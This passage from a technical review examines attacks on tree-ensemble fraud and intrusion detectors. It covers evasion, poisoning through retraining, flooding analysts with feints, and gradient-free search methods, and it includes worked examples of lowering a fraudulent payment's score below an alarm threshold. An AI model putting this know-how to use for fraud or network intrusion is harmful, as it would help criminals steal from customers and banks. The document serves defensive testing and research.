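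Intruders learn much less, since most alerts go to a console they can't see. Apruzzese and colleagues describe one exception in their 2021 analysis of intrusion detectors. If the detector is linked to a system that blocks traffic automatically, an intruder can check which connections still reach machines outside the network. But the intruder would have to know that such a link exists and applies to their traffic.

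### How the other attacks compare

| Attack | Access it requires | Payoff | Chance that the defender notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Ability to make payments or send traffic | Immediate, with each missed case | Low for a success, but a failure may cost a card or raise an alarm |
| Poisoning | Influence over the training data | Delayed until the model retrains, but can help many later attempts | Low if the changes are gradual |
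| Model theft | Many answers from the detector, or similar labelled data | Indirect, since the copy only helps to prepare an evasion | High with live queries, low with data from elsewhere |
| Provoked false alarms | Ability to cause events that the detector flags | Disruption rather than money | Certain, because every success is an alarm |

Poisoning can do more damage than evasion, but Apruzzese and colleagues point out that defenders can prevent it by denying attackers any influence over the training data. Evasion is harder to prevent because a deployed detector has to accept inputs from unknown users. Lunghi and colleagues add that a payment system processes so many transactions that even a group of fraudsters would struggle to insert enough of their own to affect training.

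Attackers steal models mostly to prepare for evasion. The attacker trains a substitute, called a surrogate, and tests inputs on it before risking a real attempt. This avoids querying the live detector, but *FRAUD-RLA* notes that the labelled payment data needed to train a surrogate is hard to get. Provoking false alarms can overload a service or its analysts, but doesn't by itself get a fraudulent payment through.

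### How evasion turns into poisoning

An attacker can sometimes poison a detector without access to its training data, by evading it. Many banks retrain their detectors on recent payments, and a fraud that nobody has noticed goes into the new training set labeled as a legitimate payment.

Suppose the three-tree detector raises an alarm at a score of 1 or more. A fraudulent payment of 250, the first in an hour, from a three-year-old account scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and passes. It falls in tree 1's leaf for amounts of 200 or more, which holds, say, eight frauds and four legitimate payments. If twelve such frauds pass and the bank records them as legitimate, the share of the leaf's examples labelled as fraud falls from two-thirds to 8 in 24, or one-third.

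Retraining might then change the leaf's output from +2 to −1. If the other trees stay the same, this also affects payments very different from the original twelve. For example, before retraining, a payment of 620 from a 10-day-old account, the first in an hour, scored 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and raised an alarm. After retraining, it scores −1 − 1 + 0 = −2 and passes.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated this process in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), using two sets of transfers from one Italian bank. The older set has 588,211 transfers from 2012 and 2013, and the newer has 475,767 from 2014 and 2015. The legitimate transfers are real, but nearly all the frauds, which make up about 1% of each set, are synthetic. The simulated bank trained its detectors on the newer set, while the attacker trained a surrogate on the older one.

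In each simulation, the attacker chose 30 victims and imitated their usual amounts and payment times. If the surrogate flagged a planned fraud, the attacker lowered the amount and checked it again, submitting only frauds that the surrogate accepted. After the bank retrained its detector, the attacker attempted larger thefts. If the detector flagged a fraud, the attacker lost access to that victim's account. The simulations covered two months and tested three strategies that differed in how greedy the attacker was. The results below are for retraining every two weeks, and each range shows the lowest and highest average among the three strategies.

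| Detector | Stolen with no knowledge of the detector | Victims whose accounts the bank eventually froze | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €42,000–65,000 | 87–91% | €265,000–347,000 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €47,000–63,000 | 83–88% | €213,000–328,000 |
| XGBoost | €147,000–265,000 | 71–72% | €363,000–468,000 |
| Neural network | €218,000–309,000 | 54–62% | €461,000–555,000 |
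| Logistic regression | €231,000–300,000 | 58–70% | €362,000–871,000 |
| Support vector machine | €187,000–350,000 | 57–67% | €836,000–1,029,000 |

The two detectors based on random forests limited the losses best, but even they caught the attacker late. The plain random forest took a median of 10 to 16 days to flag a fraud when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. None of the six detectors ever caught an attacker with full knowledge. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule, but not the model, gave no consistent advantage.

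Paladini and colleagues also tried a defence in which they altered legitimate transfers to resemble stealthy frauds, labelled them as fraud and added them to the training data. Against an attacker with no knowledge of the detector, this reduced the losses with XGBoost to €3,270 or less. False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model.

The poisoning rates imply that only about 55 to 114 missed frauds entered a set of nearly 476,000 transfers when the attacker had limited knowledge. Needing so few doesn't contradict Lunghi and colleagues, because the attacker needed the detector to fail for only 30 customers.

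It is less clear how much of the gain came from retraining. A missed fraud also enters the victim's payment history, so the next large transfer looks less unusual even to an unchanged model. None of the experiments ran the attack without retraining, and retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference. The attacker's strategy was to increase the amounts stolen, so their growth from week to week isn't clear evidence that retraining helped.

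Other assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker has a dataset from the same bank, which Paladini and colleagues admit is hard to get, and malware that watches the victims' accounts. The bank acts only when its detector flags a transfer, and no victim reports missing money. But UK Finance says that banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, so they eventually learn of those frauds and can correct the labels. The danger is greatest when a bank retrains its detector before the complaints arrive.

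One choice, the low alert threshold, makes evasion harder. The random forest flagged 7.3% of legitimate transfers and XGBoost flagged 5.0%, while the bank profile by Mestre and colleagues implies a false-positive rate of 0.027%. To keep false positives that low, a bank would need a higher threshold, which would let more fraud through.

### Criminals who adapt

Payment companies report that criminals already adjust to their controls. In enumeration, for example, criminals test many card numbers to find those that work. Help Net Security's *Criminal networks industrialize payment fraud operations* reports Visa's finding that criminals now spread these tests over many merchants, so each merchant sees too few to exceed its rate limits. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes how criminals also collect stolen card details slowly to avoid detection, then spend quickly, before fraud controls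 can respond.

When one control improves, some criminals move to another target. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* concludes that security is working but that attackers are "reallocating effort". Enumeration losses in the second half of 2025 were 16% lower than a year earlier, while scams were among the fastest-growing risks, according to the report's figures in Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud*. The EBA likewise finds that newer frauds often target payments exempt from strong authentication or manipulate customers into approving the payment themselves.

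Investment scams resemble the gradual attack in the Milan experiments. UK Finance says they often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. It doesn't say whether criminals start small for that reason or simply to win the victim's trust.

AI tools make some of this easier. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the fraud-prevention software vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts, and that synthetic identities and "selfie injections" let them bypass identity checks. In American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud*, Michael Jabbara of Visa says that AI lets criminals automate attacks with far less technical expertise.

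These cases are good evidence that criminals respond to controls, but weaker evidence about tree ensembles, because rate limits, authentication and identity checks are different mechanisms. A criminal who gets past an identity check gains a new account but doesn't necessarily learn anything about the splits in the bank's model.

### Do real attackers compute perturbations?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) object that research on evasion has little to do with what attackers do. Their position paper, by researchers and practitioners, grew out of a seminar where people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". They could not trace any incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, to adversarial examples.

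They then examined some 9,000 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used tricks known for decades. The results of a 2021 competition were similar. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

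For intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. It considers the most practical attack to be simple blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models change over time. Retraining can make an attacker's knowledge obsolete, but it can also let missed attacks into the training data.

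The evidence has gaps because successful evasions may never reach an incident database, and a sample of pages on which a detector had low confidence leaves out those it passed with high confidence. In their talk slides, the authors answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The objection is convincing about methods, but the old phishing tricks were still evasion. Attackers also don't need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests they could try random changes and keep the best. This matters for tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient.

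*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also changes what a realistic test should measure, because attackers choose the cheapest method that works and face a whole system rather than a single model. Facebook's spam defences, for instance, have several layers, and the first ones block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts. Of the 88 adversarial machine learning papers it covers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own labour.

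### When false alarms cost more

The second objection is that missed cases may not be the defender's biggest loss. Paladini and colleagues argue that undetected fraud does a bank more damage than false alarms, and they chose their models by weighting each fraud about a hundred times as heavily as a legitimate transfer. That weight is not right for every bank. At XGBoost's false-positive rate of 5.0%, the bank in Mestre and colleagues' profile would get about 211,000 false alarms a day, compared with 3,360 frauds.

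The balance also depends on who pays for fraud. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. In the first year of the UK's new reimbursement rules, victims got back 88% of the authorised-fraud losses the rules covered. A UK bank therefore has a stronger financial reason to tolerate false alarms on such payments.

The cost of false alarms affects the defender's priorities, but a fraudster still gains from every fraudulent payment the detector misses. If a bank raises its alert threshold to reduce that cost, evasion becomes easier, so an evasion result means little without the false-positive rate at which the tester measured it.

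### What survives

For payments, evasion is still the main concern if it includes easy changes of tactics as well as computed perturbations. A fraudster can profit by using smaller amounts or slower testing without knowing anything about the trees. The case is weaker for intrusions because the attacker gets so little feedback, but evasion still comes first because poisoning and model theft usually require even more access. A realistic intrusion test should include simple changes made without any feedback from the detector.

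A search with full knowledge of the model is still useful, since it can find weaknesses that an attacker might find by chance. But a test of a fixed model measures only the first round of losses. If a bank retrains on payments that its detector has passed, the tester should add the missed frauds to the training data, labeled as legitimate, then retrain the model and run the attack again.

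## What do false alarms cost, and can an attacker cause them?

Because legitimate events far outnumber malicious ones, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only a small fraction of legitimate events. False alarms take up analysts' time and delay honest customers' payments. An attacker can also cause them to hide a real attack or to push the defender into raising the alert threshold.

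### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends on how rare attacks are. Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of all events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N events, the detector raises Nπd true alarms and N(1 − π)f false ones, so

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and the detector catches 99% of those. At a false-positive rate of 1% it raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are true. If it could keep the same detection rate at lower false-positive rates, precision would improve quickly:

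| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The detection rate affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, catching 50 malicious flows instead of 99 lowers precision from 50% to 33%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detectors. The fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagines a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught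 only 70% at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be true. With fewer than the assumed two intrusions a day, a smaller share of the alarms would be true.

This effect is hard to see in research datasets because attacks make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. Zaro tested each detector on 40,000 harmless flows and 14,642 malicious ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 400 harmless flows raise an alarm, so a detector that catches nearly every attack has a precision of about 97%. At the same threshold, that detector would have a precision of 1% on the network with 100 malicious flows in a million.

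Fraud is also rare. It makes up 0.08% of payments in the bank profile by Mestre and colleagues, eight times the share of malicious flows in the example above. A false-positive rate of 1% would still reduce the profile's precision from 71% to about 6%.

### How an alert budget sets the threshold

Analysts can investigate only a limited number of alarms a day. This limit, called the alert budget, determines the lowest threshold the defender can use.

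Analysts usually have time to check few false alarms. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), from the security training institute SANS, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts. Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* found that a fully staffed security operations centre most commonly has 2 to 10 people. At that pace, ten people who did nothing else for eight hours a day could handle 480 alerts. On the network with a million flows, 99 of those would be true alarms, leaving time for 381 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. The 1% rate in Zaro's tests would require about 210 people.

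Traffic volume changes from day to day, so a fixed threshold will rarely produce as many alerts as analysts have time to review. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, therefore rank alerts by risk and let analysts work down the list until their time runs out. Across eight datasets, their combined ranking averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by each rule's severity level. A better ranking helps analysts find more attacks in the same time, but they still won't review the alerts ranked below the point where they stop.

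The threshold t also determines how hard evasion is. To evade detection, an attacker who starts from input x needs an altered input x′ that scores below t. Raising t lets more inputs pass and blocks none that passed before, so the smallest change the attacker needs shrinks or stays the same.

The three-tree detector shows how quickly it can shrink. The payment of 620, the fifth in an hour from a 10-day-old account, scores 4. The fraudster can change the amount, the rate of payment and the age of the account:

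| Alarm at a score of | Fewest features to change | Example of a sufficient change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 3 | Smaller amount, slower rate and older account |
| 1 or more | 2 | Smaller amount and slower rate |
| 2 or more | 1 | Slower rate |
| 4 or more | 1 | Any one of the three |
| 5 or more | 0 | None |

An evasion test has to set the detector's threshold to a false-positive rate the defender can tolerate. A detector that resists evasion at a false-positive rate of 1% may be much easier to evade at 0.04%.

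### How much work the alarms make

The most detailed measurements come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has a nine-member security team. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the centre between 2018 and 2022. Its monitoring system raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack.

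About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched something the organisation had a good reason to allow, such as an outdated program it still needs. At least another 27% came from failed attacks. These aren't false alarms, but somebody may still have to check that the attacks failed. Precision calculated from "malicious" and "harmless" labels can therefore understate how much unproductive work the alerts create.

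Alerts also come in clusters. In 2021 an intruder took over one of the centre's database servers and set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all from a single series of login attempts. An analyst needed to notice only one of them. Counting every alert separately can make a detector look more useful than it is, because 99 true alarms may all come from the same intrusion.

These figures come from a research network that is unusually open to outside connections. Since 2020, software has handled some of the alerts automatically. Fewer alerts would not have solved the whole problem, because 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period produced no network alert that could reveal them.

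Surveys suggest that false alarms are a widespread burden. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who encountered them "very frequently", defined as more than 80% of the time, rose from 13% to 20%. SANS also reports that two-thirds of security teams cannot keep up with their alerts.

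TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, and investigated 37%. Each person therefore investigated about 230 alerts a day, or roughly one every two minutes over eight hours, so either software did much of the work or many investigations were very brief. Security vendors sponsored both this survey and Lemon's, and they have an interest in the problem looking serious. The measurements from Illinois make the general picture believable, but not any particular percentage.

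A long run of false alarms may also make analysts worse at recognising true ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants judged simulated alarms, 32% of which were true. Those who had trained on alarms that were 52% true caught more attacks and made fewer false accusations than those who had trained on alarms that were 12% true. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a later version of the base-rate argument, Axelsson suggests that most operators lose faith in a system well before half its alarms are false. He based this estimate on research into power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

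### When the customer bears the cost

False alarms about payments also affect customers. If the bank sends a legitimate payment to an analyst, the customer has to wait. If the bank blocks it automatically, the customer may use another card or give up on the purchase, which loses the shop a sale.

Automatic blocking takes no analyst's time, so an alert budget doesn't limit it. The bank can set the threshold by comparing expected losses instead. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if a fraud goes through and C the cost of blocking a legitimate payment. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

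pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

If L is the UK's average card fraud of £158 and a wrongly blocked payment costs £10 in lost fees and goodwill, the bank should block any payment with a fraud probability above 6%. If the cost is £40, the threshold rises to 20%. Paladini and colleagues weight a fraud a hundred times as heavily as a legitimate transfer, which implies a threshold of about 1%. The formula also requires accurate probabilities from the model, and the bank has to check their accuracy separately.

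A milder response than blocking reduces C, so the defender can keep a low threshold. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) describes a Microsoft system that asked users for a second proof of identity when they logged in from unusual places. Its first version had a false-positive rate of 28%, which meant 280 million "suspicious" logins. The engineers then added rules to recognise company proxies, mobile networks and likely travel, and the rate fell below 0.001%.

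Those rules reduced false alarms by adding information the model didn't have, which is better than raising the threshold. But every exception can also hide an attack. For example, a rule that suppresses alerts for logins through a company proxy may also suppress them for an intruder who has gained access to that proxy.

### Flooding the analysts

Attackers have long been able to use false alarms against intrusion detectors. In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that "essentially disarms intrusion detection systems". Snort, a free intrusion detector, identifies known attacks by fixed patterns called signatures. Stick read these signatures and generated packets to match them, so each packet could raise an alert even though it did no harm.

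Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, write that a flood of false alerts can fill the detector's storage, exceed the rate at which the detector can send alerts, or leave the analyst unable to tell real attacks from fake ones. More hardware helps with the first two problems but not with the third.

Snort's developers responded by tracking connections. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, two machines must exchange three messages before they can send data. Once Snort ignored packets outside an established connection, an outside attacker could cause false alarms only if a machine on the monitored network replied. This makes a flood of false alarms harder to produce, but it doesn't cover attacks that need only one packet or protocols that have no connections.

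Tedesco and Aickelin also tested limiting the rate of alerts as a defence. The detector gains one token a second, holds up to ten, and uses one for each alert. When it has no tokens left, it drops new alerts or counts them in a summary. On a recording of a real flood, this reduced 300,299 alerts to 109. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules without such limits made significantly more work for analysts.

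Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) point out in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* that rate limits could help an attacker hide, because the detector may drop the alert that matters. They propose a separate limit for each step of a known attack path, so that a flood of one kind of alert doesn't use up the allowance for another. In their test, this reduced 300,741 alerts to 696. They measured alert volume and computing time, but not whether an analyst could find a real attack among the remaining alerts.

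In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) describe an informational denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker tries to exhaust analysts by mixing real attacks with feints, actions that take few resources and are intended to set off alerts. They model how stress and workload affect an operator's attention, then train software to make some alerts less noticeable so that the operator can finish investigating others. In simulations, this reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20%. They also found that the most destructive floods require too many resources from the attacker, and that when feints are resource-intensive, the attacker's best strategy is to mix them with real attacks. These results depend on simulated operators and preset rules for raising alerts.

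Accuracy does not protect a tree ensemble against feints, because the attacker wants the detector to catch them. Zaro's random forest and XGBoost model caught almost every flow from attack types in their training data, so such traffic would make a reliable feint.

The number of feints an attacker needs depends on how analysts choose which alerts to read. Suppose the ten-person team can handle 480 alerts a day and normally receives that many. If an attacker adds 4,320 more and the team picks at random, it has a 10% chance of reading any particular alert. If the team works down a list ranked by score, 480 feints that outrank the real attack are enough to keep the team from reaching it that day.

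Ranking can also help the defender, depending on how alerts are ranked. Uetz and colleagues test several principles. One ranks alerts higher when they accumulate on the same machine, which would put a concentrated flood at the top. Another ranks rare types of alert higher, which would push a repetitive flood down and leave an unusual real attack near the top.

### Making a legitimate event look malicious

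A feint is the attacker's own event. The attacker may instead want the detector to flag somebody else's. This reverses the evasion problem: the starting point is a legitimate input x with a score below the threshold t, and the attacker looks for a permitted change that produces

score(x′) ≥ t

Suppose a customer with a three-year-old account makes a payment of 150, the first in the hour. The three-tree detector gives it a score of −3 and, with the threshold at 0, lets it through. If an attacker with the customer's card details has already made three small payments in that hour, the customer's payment is the fourth and scores −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, which raises an alarm. The attacker's three payments each scored −3 and passed.

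The attack works only if the attacker can influence the features of another person's event. There are a few ways this could happen:

- **Injected or spoofed traffic.** An attacker who can insert packets with the same addresses, ports and protocol as a legitimate connection may change its flow record. Connection tracking makes this harder from outside the network.
- **Another person's account or machine.** Extra payments change the customer's recent history, and malware on an employee's computer can send traffic that seems to come from the employee.
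- **Shared features.** Some detectors count recent frauds at a shop's payment terminal. Frauds that the bank later discovers there will raise the count and make other customers' payments look riskier.

An attacker without such access cannot change the amount a customer chooses to pay, the age of the customer's account, or a server's reply to an ordinary user.

An attacker also needs a motive for reverse evasion. A fraudster with a working card can usually gain more by spending on it than by getting its owner's payments blocked, so reverse evasion makes more sense for someone who wants to harm a particular shop or customer. Feints are a simpler way to overload a network's analysts because the attacker needs to control only their own traffic.

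### How a flood can make evasion easier

A flood of false alarms may continue to help the attacker after it ends. If the defender raises the threshold to bring alarms back within budget, later attacks need smaller changes to avoid detection.

There is good evidence that defenders weaken rule-based detection in response to false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules in the Sigma format. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

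Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this is because maintainers usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. Exclusions also lasted about as long when a rule was the only one covering an attack technique as when other rules covered it too.

Many exclusions are easy to exploit. Of those that depended on a file's path, 64.1% would apply to any program given a suitable file name, which takes no special privileges. But the false alarms in this study arose from ordinary use, so the study doesn't show that an attacker can provoke a chosen exclusion. A public collection also may not reflect what companies do with their own copies. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that overloaded analysts inside organisations also use blanket suppression, which leaves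 gaps attackers can exploit.

The evidence for tree ensembles is much less direct. Tedesco and Aickelin tested signatures, Huang and Zhu simulated preset alert rules, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied rules that people had written. A higher threshold makes evasion easier for any detector that uses a score, as a matter of arithmetic. But we are inferring from how people treat rules that operators of tree ensembles would raise the threshold during a flood and leave it there afterwards.

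Some detectors could raise their alarm threshold without any human decision. Suppose a system resets its threshold every night to the 500th-highest score among the past day's flows. An attacker who adds 500 flows that outscore all the others raises the threshold to the lowest score among those 500. A malicious flow that would have raised an alarm the day before may now pass without the attacker modifying it.

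Zaro's method of setting the threshold only on flows known to be harmless avoids this, as long as the labels are right. If tired analysts dismiss the feints as false alarms and the system records them as harmless, the feints will still raise the threshold, and retraining may teach the model to ignore similar attacks. Grouping alarms by source before counting them helps, because 500 feints from one machine then take up one place in the budget. However, an attacker who can spoof addresses or control many machines can get around this.

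## How is an evading input found when the model has no gradient?

Once the defender has set the threshold, an evasion test has to search for a row that scores below it and that the attacker could produce. The standard attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. A tree ensemble's score is flat between splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack may therefore find nothing, and a tester can mistake that failure for evidence that the detector is robust.

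### Why gradient attacks stall

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, and ∇L(x) lists the slope of the loss for each feature. FGSM moves each feature by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss, which for a malicious input lowers the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the slopes after each one, and moves any feature that exceeds the budget back to its limit.

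The three-tree detector gives a score of 4 to the payment of 620, the fifth in an hour from a 10-day-old account. The score stays at 4 if the amount rises to 621, if the payment is the sixth in the hour, or if the account is a day older. All three slopes are zero, so FGSM returns the payment unchanged, and so does PGD, however many steps it takes.

Some attacks estimate the gradient by small trial steps instead of calculating it. ZOO, for example, changes one feature j by a small amount δ and computes

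[L(x + δe_j) − L(x)] / δ

where e_j is the direction of that feature. The estimate is zero unless the step crosses a split. Larger steps do cross splits, but the answers then depend on the size of the step. Lowering the amount to 250 raises the score to 6, which suggests that larger payments are safer for the fraudster, while lowering it to 199 reduces the score to 3, which suggests the opposite.

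Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) show in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* that ZOO can make a vulnerable model look robust. They attacked an XGBoost model that recognises phishing links and averaged its accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average was 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as the 0.981 without any attack, but 0.362 under Square Attack, which uses no gradient. In a separate run, XGBoost's average accuracy stayed at 0.920 as they raised the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200.

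ZOO did somewhat better against a random forest, lowering its average from 0.977 to 0.915. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the forest's smoother boundaries. A forest's score is also flat between splits, but this forest's trees were up to 12 tests deep, compared with 6 for XGBoost. A trial step therefore probably had more splits to cross.

The 0.362 is not a rate of real evasion either. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the 48 features as having two or three possible values each, but Square Attack could change them by fractional amounts, and the test did not check whether the resulting rows were valid.

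Gradient attacks can also fail on models that do have gradients. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran three such attacks on five neural networks that detect botnet traffic, and none reduced any network's accuracy. A valid row had to satisfy 360 linear rules, and the test counted every invalid row as correctly classified. An attack that produced only invalid rows would therefore have made a network look perfectly robust.

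### What the alternatives need

The alternatives differ in the information they require about the detector and the number of queries they need. In the table, the query counts for SimBA and tree-aware search are the maximums under Zaro's settings for 42 changeable features. The counts for Square Attack and HopSkipJump are the ones Rajhans and Khawarey set.

| Method | Access to the detector | Queries per input |
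|---|---|---|
| Transfer | None, but data to train a substitute | None before the real attempt |
| SimBA | Score | 168 |
| Square Attack | Score | 150 |
| HopSkipJump | Alarm or no alarm | 160, plus those for binary searches |
| Tree-aware search | Splits and score | 6,300 |
| Symbolic prediction | Complete trees | None, because it reads the trees directly |
| Leaf-tuple attack | Complete trees | None, because it reads the trees directly |

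On a live payment system, 150 queries would mean 150 payments. A defender who has a copy of the model can run thousands of queries for almost nothing, so the number of queries matters mainly when a test is meant to imitate a particular attacker.

### Borrowing a gradient

A transfer attack runs FGSM or PGD on a substitute model that has a gradient, usually a neural network, and submits the result to the real detector. It fails when the changes that lower the substitute's score don't lower the detector's. For example, if the substitute generally scores smaller payments as less suspicious, the attack may lower the 620 payment to 250, which would raise the three-tree detector's score. An attack can lose much of its strength even when both models are neural networks. At Zaro's largest budget, PGD reduced one network's detection rate to 22.0% when it used that network's own gradient, but only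 to 75.8% when it used a substitute's.

### Searching by score

An attack that can see the score needs no slope, because it can try a change and check whether the score falls. SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), does this in one direction at a time. In a table, each direction is one feature:

1. Pick a feature at random from those not yet tried.
2. Add the step ε to it and query the detector.
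3. If the score falls, keep the change. If not, try subtracting ε.
4. If neither helps, restore the feature and go on to the next.

Zaro went through all the changeable features twice in this way. SimBA's weakness is that it tries only two values per feature. If the budget lets the amount of the 620 payment change by up to 350, SimBA tries 970, which leaves the score at 4, and 270, which raises it to 6, so it keeps the amount at 620. That is the right decision here, but if some tree gave a low output only for amounts between 400 and 500, SimBA would miss it.

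Square Attack changes several features at once. In an image, it recolours a random square of pixels and keeps the change if the loss increases. A feature row has no squares, so it changes a random group of features instead. This can find an evasion that requires two features to change together, which SimBA may miss because neither change helps alone. But the search is random, so two runs can give different answers, and 150 queries cover very few of the possible groups among 48 features.

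Genetic search also works on tree ensembles. It keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates the best ones, and can favour rows that obey the rules of the domain. Simonetto and colleagues report that the genetic attack MOEVA had the highest success rate of the earlier methods they tested, but that their own gradient attack on neural networks was 75 times faster, so they combined the two. Only the slower genetic attack can be used on a tree ensemble, because the ensemble has no gradient.

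### Searching by decisions alone

HopSkipJump needs only the detector's decision. It starts from a row that passes and works back towards the original to find the boundary between passing and raising an alarm. For example, it could start from a payment of 100 that scores −3, the first in an hour from a 60-day-old account.

A binary search along the straight line to the original payment starts at the midpoint, which raises an alarm. The point a quarter of the way along also raises one, but the point an eighth of the way along passes. The search converges on the point where the amount reaches 200. There, the payment count is about 1.8 and the account is about 50 days old.

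The attack then makes small random changes around that point and records which ones pass. It averages them to estimate which way the boundary faces, steps away from the boundary in that direction, and starts another binary search towards the original input.

At this point on the boundary, only the amount matters. The random changes are too small to reach the splits at 4 payments and 30 days, so they give no information about them. If the attack steps back to an amount of 150 and searches again, it reaches 200 with a count of about 2.1 and an age of about 46 days. The attack is slowly getting closer to the original, but it has to pass through fractional payment counts, which are impossible.

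With more trees, the boundary has many corners, and the search can get stuck in one. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) illustrates this with three small trees. To reach a better evasion by following the boundary, an attack would first have to move further from the original input, which it cannot do if it accepts only improvements.

HopSkipJump also seems to need more queries as the number of features grows. In Rajhans and Khawarey's tests on XGBoost, it was almost as strong as Square Attack on a dataset with 10 features but much weaker on one with 83. The datasets differed in other ways, so the number of features may not explain the result.

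### Trying both sides of every split

To decide how far to move a feature, an attack that can read the trees only needs to try one value on each side of every split within the budget. Zaro's tree-aware search does this for each changeable feature in turn, also tries both ends of the permitted range, and keeps the value that gives the lowest score. It makes three passes over the features.

With a rescaled budget of 0.45, the 620 payment can have any amount from 170 to 1,070. The amount has splits at 200 and 300, so there are six values to try:

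| Amount | 170 | 199 | 200 | 299 | 300 | 1,070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The search keeps 199, which is as good as 170 and closer to the original. It then finds that a payment count of 3 lowers the score to 0, and that an account age of 30 days lowers it to −3. It has found an evasion in one pass, after trying 14 values.

This search is exact for a single feature if it tries every split. Zaro limits it to 24 splits per flow and feature, chosen at random if there are more. The search can still fail when an evasion needs two simultaneous changes. If a tree's low-scoring leaf requires both a small amount and an old account, changing either alone may not lower the score, in which case the search keeps neither change.

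### Symbolic prediction

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses greedy coordinate descent to look for an evasion that changes as few features as possible. At each step, the algorithm considers every possible change to a single feature and makes the one that moves the score furthest towards the other class. It repeats this until the score crosses the threshold.

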